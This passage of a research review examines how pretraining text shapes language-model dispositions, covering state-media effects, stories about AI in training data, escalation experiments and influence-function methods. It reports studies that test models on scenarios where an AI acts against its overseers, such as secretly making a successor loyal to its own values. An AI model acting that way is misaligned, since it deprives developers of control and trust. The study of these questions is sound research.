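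Newer models also completed more of the state phrases, but some of that increase may come from changes to the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, another page on the site, the new version looks for the expected ending anywhere in a model's response, while the original checked only the beginning. The researchers rescored the older models the same way, but they told the newer models to continue the text without comment and allowed them longer responses, which gave them more chances to match. Comparing state phrases with general phrases within one model avoids this problem, and the original finding still holds in that comparison.

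The website does not repeat the continued-pretraining experiment. The newest model in that experiment is still Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, so the only direct test of cause and effect uses small, older models.

### Whether the six studies add up

Waight and colleagues anticipate most of these objections. "No single piece of evidence is decisive on its own," they write, but they argue that the influence of state media control on training data best explains the six results taken together. This is reasonable when different studies rule out different alternatives. For example, patriotism among Chinese writers could explain much of the Chinese–English gap, but it explains less well why scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news, or why the gap in other countries varies with press freedom.

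The six studies do much less to rule out post-training as the cause, and the agreement among the three audits does not help, because all three tested only finished models. An audit of a finished model cannot distinguish between two possible origins of the gap. Post-training could have created it, if a company's Chinese-speaking raters preferred answers favourable to China. The leaning could also have come from the corpus, with post-training reducing it only in English because the company did most of its work on political balance in that language.

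Testing base models in both languages would help to separate the two cases. Bladon and Bent's base models gave China higher scores in Chinese, which is evidence that the corpus has an effect, though mostly a small one.

State text in the corpus is also unlikely to be the only influence. Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o and found that DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China for 99 per cent of the prompts in both languages combined. The two companies may well have used different amounts of Chinese text, but the researchers distinguish influence through training data from the Chinese government's direct regulation of companies like DeepSeek.

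As of December 2026, a search found no published criticism of the study's methods, and early coverage mostly accepted its conclusion. Hendrix (2026) ends *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* by telling readers to expect their chatbots to repeat propaganda. That overstates the findings, because a more favourable answer in Chinese need not be false or even one-sided.

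None of the six studies estimates how much of the Chinese–English gap in commercial models comes from state text. Researchers could measure this by pretraining two models from scratch on the same Chinese and English text, except that for one model they would replace the 1.64 per cent of Chinese documents that match state-coordinated media with other Chinese text. If both models then received identical post-training, any reliable difference between their Chinese–English gaps would be the effect of those documents.

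## Changing the pretraining data while keeping post-training fixed

The most direct way to test whether pretraining text causes a disposition is to train models that differ only in that text, give them identical post-training, and compare them. Waight and colleagues came close by continuing pretraining on state news, but they started from a finished base model. The best examples of changing the data earlier in pretraining concern dispositions that are not geopolitical.

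Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early political version of this experiment, now mainly of historical interest, in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They measured the political leanings of pretrained models, then trained hate speech and misinformation detectors on top of them. The models reinforced the polarization in their training corpora and passed their leanings on to the detectors. Each detector did a single task, so we can learn little from the study about what happens when developers turn a model into an assistant.

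### Stories about AI in the pretraining text

Tice and colleagues tested whether writing about AI in the training data affects how a model behaves when it acts as an AI assistant. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They trained one on the text as collected. For another, they removed documents about AI, using a list of terms that flagged about 9 per cent of the web text. For the other two, they kept all the text and added documents written by language models, about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The added documents include imitation news articles, research papers and science fiction.

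The test has 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action is misaligned, meaning it serves the AI's own ends against the intentions of the people it works for. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers posed each scenario in eight versions, with the options in both orders. They had generated the added documents from 2,671 of the scenarios and held back the other 1,503.

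All four models then received the same instruction tuning on about two million conversations and the same DPO on roughly 250,000 pairs of answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. All columns except the second use the questions that have matching documents.

| Pretraining text | Base model | Base model, held-back questions | After post-training, "AI assistant" prompt | After post-training, "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt |
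|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 41 | 34 |
| Documents about AI removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 28 |
| Negative stories added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 21 |
| Positive stories added | 9 | 6 | 12 | 9 |

Adding positive stories changed the base model far more than removing existing text about AI did. The effect extended to the held-back questions, so the model had not just memorized the right answers, although those questions also came from writing on AI safety and covered similar dangers. The negative stories had a small effect on the matching questions and none on the held-back ones.

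Much of the effect of the positive stories survived post-training. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, the unfiltered model made the misaligned choice 34 per cent of the time and the model with positive stories 9 per cent. The "AI assistant" prompt allows a fairer comparison with the base models, because the researchers had also told those models that they were AI systems. In that comparison, the gap between the two models shrank from 36 percentage points before post-training to 29 afterwards, so about four fifths of it remained.

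The gap also remained after another 730 million tokens of fine-tuning on programming and multiple-choice questions. But when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and the positive stories did not consistently protect against this. Evidently, a disposition from pretraining can persist through ordinary training but still be overridden by training that opposes it.

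### An effect that changed direction

Oddly, the effect of the negative stories reversed after post-training. Before post-training, the model trained on them made misaligned choices 6 points more often than the unfiltered model. After both models received the same post-training, it made them 14 points less often than the unfiltered model under the "AI assistant" prompt and 13 points less often under the other prompt.

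Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with plenty of exposure to bad behaviour is easier to train away from it. On this view, the model learned to recognize the misaligned option from the stories, then learned to avoid it in post-training. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on these models. The model's rate of misaligned choices also fell substantially before post-training, in roughly the first 8 billion tokens of midtraining, although the share of negative stories in the data had not changed. The researchers have no explanation for this drop. They also trained only one model per condition, and their error bars cover differences between prompts, not between training runs, so chance could account for part of the reversal.

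If the reversal is real, there is no simple way to divide credit between pretraining and post-training. In the invented two-by-two example earlier, all the effects had the same sign, so averaging over the two orders made some sense. Here the total change from the unfiltered base model to the post-trained model with negative stories is −18 points, from 45 to 27. The stories contribute +6 if added first and −14 if added second, for an average of −4. Post-training contributes −4 or −24, for an average of −14. The stories made the base model somewhat worse and the finished model a good deal better, but averaging the two effects makes it look as if the stories made little difference.

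The same numbers show that tests of base models can mislead, since anyone who had tested only the base models would have predicted the wrong direction for the finished ones.

### Timing and amount

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the stories late. They trained some models on the stories only during midtraining, and others after it, in an extra billion tokens of which half were stories. Both methods used about 500 million tokens of stories, compared with 5.5 billion when the stories were included throughout training. The finished models in this table had the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt. The corresponding figures for the unfiltered model are 45 and 34.

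| When the stories were added | Negative, base | Negative, after post-training | Positive, base | Positive, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 51 | 21 | 9 | 9 |
| Midtraining only | 67 | 42 | 6 | 14 |
| Extra training after midtraining | 74 | 43 | 1 | 9 |

A tenth as much text had a larger effect on the base models when it came at the end of training. Late training on positive stories gave most of the benefit. Late training on negative stories, as one would have expected, made the finished model more misaligned than the unfiltered one, at 42 per cent against 34. Negative stories therefore do not always make a model easier to correct. Whether they do may depend on their timing or amount, and the experiment changed both at once.

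Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found no single best time to start adding safety data to pretraining. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and began adding refusals and rewritten versions of harmful text at the start, after 20 per cent of training or after 60 per cent. With ordinary sampling, the later starts gave the safest base models. With a search method that drops any continuation the model is likely to flag as harmful, adding the data from the beginning worked best. Models given this data earlier were also trained on more of it, so the effects of timing and amount are again hard to separate.

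Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) test the effect of order more cleanly in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They gave copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 model with a billion parameters the same two blocks of text in opposite orders. One block was ordinary web pages, and the other was safety text, made up of harmful requests with critiques of unsafe replies. After identical instruction tuning, they applied DPO with general preference data, which makes these models refuse fewer harmful requests. Averaged over three tests, the refusal rate fell by 21 points when the safety text had come last and by 36 points when it had come first.

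Their main experiment shows that stage-by-stage tracing can miss an effect of pretraining. Six copies of the model differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After instruction tuning, they scored within about a point of one another on refusal, instruction following and general ability. DPO then lowered refusal by 32 points in the copy that had finished pretraining on web text and by 24 points in the copy that had finished on safety text. A researcher who tested only the instruction-tuned checkpoints would have wrongly concluded that the difference in pretraining no longer mattered. However, the protection from safety text shrank as the amount of earlier pretraining grew, from about 9 points after 49 billion tokens to about half a point after 4 trillion, which is closer to the amount used for commercial models.

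### How little post-training it can take

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions in which dispositions from midtraining do not last. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, and another copy on documents about clerks who maximize profit. They then trained both copies on 8,192 examples of the task in which the two principles lead to the same choice.

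In cases where the principles conflicted, each model mostly acted on its midtraining. One followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the other maximized profit 92 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2 per cent) replaced by ones that favoured the opposite principle, these rates dropped to 13 and 46 per cent. The charter model could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, even though it now rarely followed it.

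The effect of midtraining also depended on the type of post-training. In a smaller model, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following choices by 34 points when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Most of these results come from a single seed.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* directly follows up the work on AI stories. According to Baines and colleagues' summary, the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during reasoning training, and midtraining brought no clear improvement in realistic conversations or in tasks where the model acts over many steps. Tice and colleagues used neither reasoning training nor reinforcement learning, so their figure of four fifths is probably too high for a current commercial model.

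These findings are reasonably consistent if the effect of post-training depends on how closely its examples match the situations tested. The 164 examples were about exactly the choice in the test. Tice and colleagues used safety examples mostly about dangerous requests from users, but few probably resembled the scenarios in which an AI deceives its developers. A geopolitical leaning would then be most likely to survive if the post-training data rarely mention international disputes. A developer who wanted to override it might need only a few hundred well-chosen examples.

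### Swapping the instruction data between base models

The main comparison by Tice and colleagues used the same post-training recipe for every model, so it could not show how much a different recipe would have changed the results. Itzhak and colleagues varied both the base model and the instruction data, in a design they call cross-tuning. They tuned each of two base models, OLMo 7B and Google's T5 11B, on its own usual instruction dataset and on the other's. With three seeds for each combination, this made twelve models.

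They tested the models for 32 biases known from human psychology. In the test for anchoring, for example, a model decides what share of a budget to allocate, and one of two versions of the question first mentions 74 per cent. The score is the normalized difference between the answers to the two versions and ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Each model has 32 scores, and the researchers asked whether the models group by base model or by instruction dataset when compared on these scores.

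One of their measures is the silhouette score. If a is a model's average distance from the others in its own group and b its average distance from the models in the other group, its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b).

The average over all models is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 when the grouping means nothing.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
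|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction dataset | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Chance | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Only the grouping by base model was statistically significant. When the researchers used separate scores for each scenario instead of one per bias, both groupings were significant, with values of 0.066 for the base model and 0.034 for the dataset. They also checked six models that other groups had made from Llama 2 and Mistral. The values there were 0.096 for the base model and 0.014 for the dataset, but the researchers did not mark either as significant.

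Itzhak and colleagues conclude that these biases come mainly from pretraining. The base model mattered more than the dataset, but the silhouette score of 0.104 is low, and models built on different base models were only 12 per cent further apart than models that shared one. Much of the variation seems to have come from neither the base model nor the dataset.

Some of the variation in bias scores came from the random seeds. Three versions of OLMo, tuned on the same data with different seeds, scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 for status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are. Three versions of T5 scored −0.04, −0.08 and +0.67 for in-group bias, the tendency to favour one's own group. A researcher with only the third T5 model would have reported a strong bias and looked for its cause in the data. Scores on a test of factual knowledge differed by only about a percentage point between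 seeds in most cases, so a stable score on a standard benchmark does not guarantee that a disposition is stable.

Pretraining text also may not explain the grouping. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as corpus, and any of these could make models with the same base more alike. The fine-tuning method may also have preserved more of the base model's influence, because the researchers trained a limited set of added weights instead of the whole model. They also did no preference optimization, the stage that Payne credits with restraining GPT-5.2.

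Work on partisan opinion appears to support the opposite conclusion. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and attributes their partisan leaning to tuning rather than pretraining. But the researchers, like Bladon and Bent, never varied the pretraining data, so they cannot rule out that it affected how partisan each tuned model became.

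### From AI systems to states

Neither the study of AI stories nor cross-tuning tests geopolitical dispositions. The safest conclusions to carry over are that a difference in pretraining can remain visible after identical post-training, and that its size, or even its direction, can depend on the post-training used. There is less reason to expect effects as large as the fall from 45 to 9 per cent.

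Text about AI may influence an assistant more directly than text about states does. The prompt identifies the model as an AI, and the added documents describe what AIs do, so the model only has to continue the pattern. A history of the July crisis of 1914 describes the actions of emperors and foreign ministers instead. The closest parallel in geopolitics is a wargame in which the prompt casts the model as a head of government, which makes the behaviour of past governments relevant in the same way. The link is probably weaker when a user asks an assistant which of two countries acted more justifiably.

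The added documents were also unusually well targeted, since the researchers generated them from the test questions. When Tice and colleagues instead used about 880 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include kind and loyal AI companions, the results were much worse. They suggest that too much of the text was plot and scenery, or that a model this small could not generalize from everyday kindness to high-stakes decisions. Most writing about war and diplomacy is more like the rewritten fiction than the targeted documents.

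The result closest to geopolitics is in an appendix by Baines and colleagues, where midtraining on pro-America documents made models more pro-America. This supports the idea that training text can give a model a preference for a country. However, these documents openly took America's side, and ordinary news or history might have a much weaker effect.

### A matching experiment on escalation

The same design could test Rivera and colleagues' suggestion that models learn to escalate from the scholarly literature. Researchers would train models on four corpora, identical except for about 1 per cent of the text:

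| Corpus | Extra text |
|---|---|
| Deterrence | Strategic writing on threats, credibility and nuclear use |
| Diplomacy | Detailed accounts of negotiations and of crises that ended peacefully |
| War | Military history and accounts of campaigns |
| Control | Writing of similar length, date and difficulty about unrelated decisions |

*Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) describes continued pretraining of Qwen 2.5 on long accounts of decisions that weigh human, ecological and AI welfare. The share of test scenarios in which the model found an option that was good for all parties rose from 55 to 83 per cent. Training on an equal amount of similar writing without the welfare content lowered the share to 43 per cent, so extra practice at reading about decisions does not explain the gain. The test used only 40 scenarios and one seed, and the drop from 55 to 43 per cent amounts to five scenarios.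 A study of geopolitical dispositions would still need the same kind of control, a model trained on an equal amount of similar text without the geopolitical content.

Each model would then go through three post-training recipes. The first would be general instruction tuning with no examples about conflict. The second would add preference optimization, also with no examples about conflict. The third would include a small share of examples, perhaps 2 per cent, that favour restraint in a crisis, to test whether so few are enough to override the effect of the corpus. The researchers would run the same wargame after each stage, with a fixed history, shuffled actions and invented countries that appear in none of the added text.

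If D(c, r) is the escalation rate with corpus c and recipe r, the quantity of most interest is

[D(war, r₂) − D(control, r₂)] − [D(war, r₁) − D(control, r₁)].

It is zero when the war writing has the same effect under both recipes. Experience with negative AI stories suggests that it may not be zero. A model pretrained on a lot of writing about war might escalate more as a base model but respond better to training in restraint. The effect of the deterrence corpus is hard to predict even before post-training, because the corpus contains long discussions of nuclear strikes meant to explain how to avoid them.

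The number of seeds determines how small an effect the experiment could detect. Suppose escalation rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across runs that differ only in their seed. With n runs per corpus, the standard error of the difference between two corpora is 5√(2/n), or 4.1 points for three runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval would then extend about 11 points either way, so the experiment could miss a difference of 10 points. With six runs per corpus, the interval would extend about 6 points either way. Each run has to include pretraining, because repeating only the fine-tuning would leave out any variation that arises in pretraining.

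Cost is the main obstacle. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000, including post-training, so training three seeds on each of four corpora would cost about $420,000. Adding more post-training recipes is relatively cheap, since each round of DPO took them five hours on six processors. Adding the text only in midtraining would cut the cost of each run to roughly a tenth, if cost is proportional to the number of tokens. But the negative stories had opposite effects when added early and late, so researchers would still need some full runs to check that adding text only in midtraining gives the same result.

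Putting several experiments into one model can also save money. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a version of OLMo 2 1B whose pretraining data contained many controlled experiments. This model answered 55.2 per cent of 10,000 benchmark questions correctly, compared with 55.5 per cent for the ordinary model. An escalation study could share training runs, and their cost, with studies of unrelated subjects. The deterrence, diplomacy and war texts would still need separate models, because all three may affect the same decisions.

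## How influence functions work and what they recover from pretraining data

Controlled pretraining tests only the few kinds of text that researchers decide to vary, and each comparison requires training new models. Training data attribution instead starts with a behaviour of a trained model and scores training examples by how much each contributed to it. Influence functions, the best-known attribution method, estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) traces them to robust statistics in the 1970s, and their use in deep learning to a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang.

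A reliable method of this kind would give a researcher a ranked list of the documents that make a model more willing to launch a nuclear strike. Recent tests suggest that such lists contain relevant text, at least for small models and narrow properties. It is much less clear that the method would work for a diffuse disposition in a chat model.

### Deriving the formula

Let θ be the list of a model's weights and L(z, θ) the loss on a training example z. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) lists the slope of that loss with respect to each weight. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives of the average loss, which measure how quickly its slopes change as the weights change.

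Suppose training has found the weights θ* that minimize the average loss R(θ) over n examples, so that ∇R(θ*) = 0. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes

R(θ) + εL(z, θ).

At the new minimum θ(ε), the total slope is zero again:

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to 0 gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*).

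The weights move in a direction that reduces the loss on z. They move less in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because a shift there would raise the loss on the other examples more.

The last step turns this shift in the weights into a change in behaviour. Let f(θ) be any smooth measure of what the model does, such as its log-odds of choosing a nuclear strike in a certain crisis. By the chain rule,

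df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

This is the influence score of z. If it is positive, giving z more weight would raise f. Removing z altogether corresponds to ε = −1/n, so it should change f by about −1/n times the score. (Researchers often measure f as a loss, or define influence by removal, either of which reverses the sign.)

A small example shows how good the approximation is. The data are 0, 0, 0 and 4, the model has a single weight θ, and the loss on a data point x is ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ* = 1. At θ*, the gradient for the 4 is 1 − 4 = −3 and the Hessian is 1, so dθ/dε = 3. Let the model's answer f be θ itself. Removing the 4 means setting ε to −¼, so the formula predicts that the answer changes by −0.75. The actual change is −1, because the mean of the remaining points is 0.

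The error arises because the formula is a linear approximation. The exact change in the optimum is 3ε/(1 + ε), but the formula gives only 3ε. It leaves out the fact that removing the 4 raises each remaining point's weight in the average from a quarter to a third. In this model, the estimate is always too small by the share of the data removed, which is 25 per cent for one point in four and one part in a million for one document in a million. The error would therefore be negligible for a single document in a web corpus if a language model's loss had such a simple shape. It may not be negligible when a large group of documents is removed, or for a real network's loss, whose curvature changes as the weights move.

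### Approximations for language models

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers stop training language models well before that, and the loss is flat or curves downwards in many directions. Researchers therefore replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, an approximation that never has negative curvature. They also add a constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. In the small example, damping of 0.5 would change the estimate from −0.75 to −0.5. Damping keeps the calculation stable but shrinks the estimated effects, especially in flat directions.

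After these changes, the score no longer estimates exactly what retraining without the example would do. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, interpret it as a measure of how much a trained model's preferences change when an example gets more weight. The score is still useful for finding text that matters, but it doesn't establish that the text caused the preferences in the counterfactual sense.

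The other obstacle is the size of H, which would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights, far too many to store, let alone invert. The common methods differ mainly in how much of the curvature they keep.

Gradient similarity, or GradSim, ignores curvature. It scores a training example by how closely its gradient aligns with the gradient of the query, meaning the behaviour under study. This takes little compute, but it treats a change to a weight that strongly affects the loss on thousands of documents the same as a change to one that hardly affects it.

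*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, a method that keeps a rough version of the curvature. TrackStar first divides each entry of a gradient by its typical size, then uses random projection to compress the gradient to about 65,000 numbers. It estimates the curvature from how these compressed gradients vary together, corrects for it, and rescales every gradient to the same length. Each training example's compressed gradient is computed once and reused for every query. This let Chang and colleagues search all 160 billion tokens of the corpus behind a model with 8 billion parameters, where earlier work had searched small samples. However, compression loses detail, and gradients from the training text only loosely indicate the curvature of the loss.

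K-FAC models the curvature more faithfully, one layer at a time. A layer's gradient is the product of the activations entering the layer and the signal that comes back from the loss. K-FAC averages the curvature of each separately and multiplies the results. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces a table of about 280 trillion entries with two tables of about 17 million each. But it ignores interactions between layers and assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the returning signal. EK-FAC corrects part of the error from the independence assumption by measuring the curvature again along each of K-FAC's main directions, which takes another pass through the data. The correction may not be worth the extra pass. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found that 56.1 per cent of the top-ranked examples were relevant with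 the correction and 55.9 per cent without it.

### Querying a disposition

Suppose a researcher scores training documents by their effect on one answer, "Launch a strike on the enemy fleet". The gradient of that answer's probability reflects everything that makes its words more likely, including the subject of navies, the imperative mood and the format of the prompt. A document about a naval battle shares many of these features, so it can rank highly even if it doesn't make the model more aggressive. Chang and colleagues had this problem with factual questions, where the top results tended to match the question's template. They reduced it by giving less weight to the roughly 1,000 gradient components most typical of the questions as a group.

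For a disposition, a better query compares two answers to the same crisis. Let cⱼ be one of m crises, eⱼ an escalatory answer to it and rⱼ a restrained one. The measure of behaviour is then

f(θ) = (1/m) Σⱼ [log p(eⱼ | cⱼ) − log p(rⱼ | cⱼ)].

The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so a document's contrast score is its score for the escalatory answer minus its score for the restrained one, averaged over the crises. In an invented example, a history of naval warfare scores 5.0 for striking the fleet and 4.8 for negotiating about it, while an essay on why threats must be carried out scores 2.0 and 0.5. A query on either answer alone would rank the naval history first, but the contrast ranks the essay first, with 1.5 against 0.2.

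Averaging over many varied crises should also mostly cancel differences between paired answers that are unrelated to escalation, such as a mention of a particular weapon. But a difference that recurs in every pair will not cancel. If the escalatory answers are always shorter and blunter, the method will find blunt text. The two sets of answers should therefore match in length and style, and if the model answers with letters, each option should appear equally often as A and as B.

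Dai and colleagues used queries of this form to study grammar, with between 307 and 462 sentence pairs for each rule. Instead of the plain difference m between the two log-probabilities, they used −log σ(m), with σ as in the DPO formula. This gives most weight to pairs on which the model is undecided or wrong, which makes sense for studying how a model acquires a rule but could be a poor choice for studying a strong disposition. A crisis in which the model favours escalation by 20 to 1 would count only about a tenth as much as one in which it is evenly split, so the query would give little weight to the cases that most need explaining.

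Contrasts do not always make much difference. Sindlinger and colleagues found them essential for two of the four grammatical rules they studied. For the other two, and for facts, ranking documents by the correct answer alone gave much the same results. Escalation is probably more like the first two, because the competing answers to a crisis share most of their vocabulary. (Other methods query a concept inside the model instead of an answer.)

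### Removing a property and looking for it again

A reader can usually think of some reason why each document in a list of influential documents might matter. Sindlinger and colleagues used a stricter test than plausibility. They removed every sentence with a certain property from a corpus, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the reduced one. They kept only the questions that the first model answered correctly and the second did not, since the removed sentences presumably explain those answers. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each question came from the removed set.

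The models were small, with up to 356 million parameters and 5.6 billion tokens of training text. The properties were four points of English grammar and a set of facts linking two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. The table gives the percentage of the top ten sentences that had the property, for the model with the most training text. The scores are contrasts between a correct and an incorrect sentence. BM25 is a standard keyword search that does not use the model.

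| Property | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 | Below K-FAC |
| "Not playing anymore", not "playing anymore" | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 | Below K-FAC |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 | About the same as K-FAC |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 | 100 |

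K-FAC was the best influence method for all four rules. Sindlinger and colleagues describe GradSim as consistently the weakest, but TrackStar did worse on word order in questions. BM25's perfect score for "himself" is less surprising given that the researchers had identified the relevant sentences by searching for such words. When a property consists of a few particular words, a keyword search takes less compute than an influence method and can work better.

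TrackStar did best on facts, but at most 35 per cent of its top ten sentences mentioned both names, and for a model trained on Wikipedia only 26 per cent did. This is still far better than chance, since the sentences removed for all the facts together made up about 1 per cent of each corpus. For the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned just one of the two names. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably rank highly because rescaling every gradient to the same length exaggerates the effect of a name in a very short text.

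Those sentences may not all be mistakes. A model that often reads about Paris is more likely to answer "Paris" to many questions, including the right one. Chang and colleagues distinguish passages that influence the model's answer from passages that state the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one extra step on each retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. TrackStar's passages raised it more than BM25's, but BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact. The two kinds of passage overlapped more in larger models and in models with more training. A query about which country acted justifiably might similarly retrieve documents that mention China often but do not defend it. These documents could be a cause of the model's preference, but a reader looking for propaganda would dismiss them.

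The results for facts are also quite noisy. In the Wikipedia experiment, removing the relevant text turned 261 correct answers into wrong ones and 158 wrong answers into correct ones. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the reversals to interference. Once Warsaw is gone from the corpus, for instance, it no longer competes with Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. But each setting had only one pair of models, and the two received their data in different orders, so some answers may have changed in either direction by chance. If so, failing to find a cause for those changes doesn't count against influence functions.

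Searching a full corpus is also harder than small tests suggest. TRAK, an earlier gradient method, does fairly well at picking out the sentence that supports a fact from about 300 others. Its average score is 0.401, where 1 means the right sentence always comes first and 0.5 means it always comes second. When Chang and colleagues ran it on all 19.6 million sentences in the collection, the score fell to 0.001, largely because of how TRAK calculates and scales its gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues searched samples of about 5 million sentences, far fewer than a modern pretraining corpus contains.

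### Properties that do not sit in particular sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues state two assumptions behind the retraining test. A filter must separate the examples that have the property from those that don't, and the model must learn the property from individual examples that have it, not from a combination of many others. They chose grammar rules and facts that seemed likely to meet both conditions, but the filters were still imperfect. The filter for word order in questions found 62 per cent of the relevant sentences in a hand-checked sample.

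A readiness to escalate may well meet neither condition. A model could learn it from thousands of histories, news reports and novels in which leaders answer threats with force, even if no single text recommends it. Researchers would have no clear set of documents to remove, and if they removed the most obvious ones, the model might learn the same pattern from the rest. Results from the retraining test are therefore better evidence about whether influence functions could find the source of a slogan, or of a claim about who owns Crimea, than about whether they could explain a readiness to escalate.

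Dai and colleagues give some reason for optimism because they looked specifically for indirect evidence. For each of 15 grammatical rules, they excluded every sentence that a filter identified as a direct example. They then retrained the model without the 60,000 remaining sentences that had the highest influence, about 2.5 per cent of a Wikipedia corpus. They repeated this with five models that started from different random weights.

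Removing these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and vocabulary, for every rule and in every model. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. It was also larger than the drop from removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25. Removing the evidence for one rule lowered accuracy on that rule by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points when the evidence for a different rule was removed.

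This design seems better suited to dispositions, because researchers don't need to know in advance what the relevant text looks like. They could rank the documents in a corpus by their influence on escalation, remove the top few per cent, retrain, and test the new model on crises not used in the ranking. The control would be a model retrained without an equal amount of randomly chosen text about war and diplomacy, since a model might escalate less only because it knows less about war.

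The evidence still comes from tests of grammar, in models with about 67 million parameters trained for 40 passes over the corpus. For Olmo 3, 2.5 per cent of the pretraining data would be about 150 billion tokens. Midtraining, which used 100 billion tokens, would be a more practical place to start.

Repetition also makes the influence of political text hard to measure. Removing one copy of a state news article would hardly affect a model trained on a thousand copies, even if removing all of them would. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that measuring the effect of one example at a time tends to miss group effects like this. Copies made up about half of the articles in WorldStateMedia, so a study of state media should add up the scores of matching documents before ranking them, then check the total by removing the whole group.

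### From a pretraining document to a chat model

Everything so far concerns a model at the end of pretraining. The derivation fails at its first step for a chat model, because post-training has moved the weights away from the minimum of the pretraining loss, and the final objective does not include the pretraining documents.

The simplest approach is to apply the formula anyway, using the chat model's weights throughout. This is possible because the chat model still predicts tokens. But the result measures how the chat model would change if it trained on a document now, which may differ from what that document contributed during pretraining.

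Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, proposed following the effect through both stages, and Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, extended this to models with billions of parameters. Bao and colleagues assume that fine-tuning leaves the weights close to where pretraining left them. They represent this by adding a penalty for distance, so that the fine-tuned weights θ₂ minimize

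R₂(θ) + (α/2)‖θ − θ₁‖²,

where R₂ is the average fine-tuning loss, θ₁ the pretrained weights and α a constant. At the minimum, ∇R₂(θ₂) + α(θ₂ − θ₁) = 0. A small change in θ₁ therefore changes θ₂ by α(H₂ + αI)⁻¹ times as much, where H₂ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss and I is the identity matrix. Combining this with the one-stage formula gives the influence of a pretraining document z on the chat model's behaviour:

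−α ∇f(θ₂)ᵀ (H₂ + αI)⁻¹ H₁⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₁).

(Bao and colleagues leave out the α at the front, which does not affect the ranking, and use the opposite sign.)

In an extension of the small example, the model learns the mean of 0, 0, 0 and 4, then fine-tunes on a single data point, 5. With α = 1, it settles at 3, halfway between its pretrained answer of 1 and the new target. If the 4 had been missing from pretraining, the model would have started from 0 and ended at 2.5, a change of −0.5. The formula predicts −0.375, half its earlier estimate of −0.75. With α = 0.25, the true change would be −0.2, and with α = 0 the pretraining data would have no effect on the final answer.

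The estimated size of pretraining's influence depends on α, which the researcher adds afterwards, since ordinary fine-tuning includes no such penalty. The method can reasonably rank pretraining documents against one another, but it cannot show whether pretraining or post-training contributed more, because the choice of α largely determines the answer.

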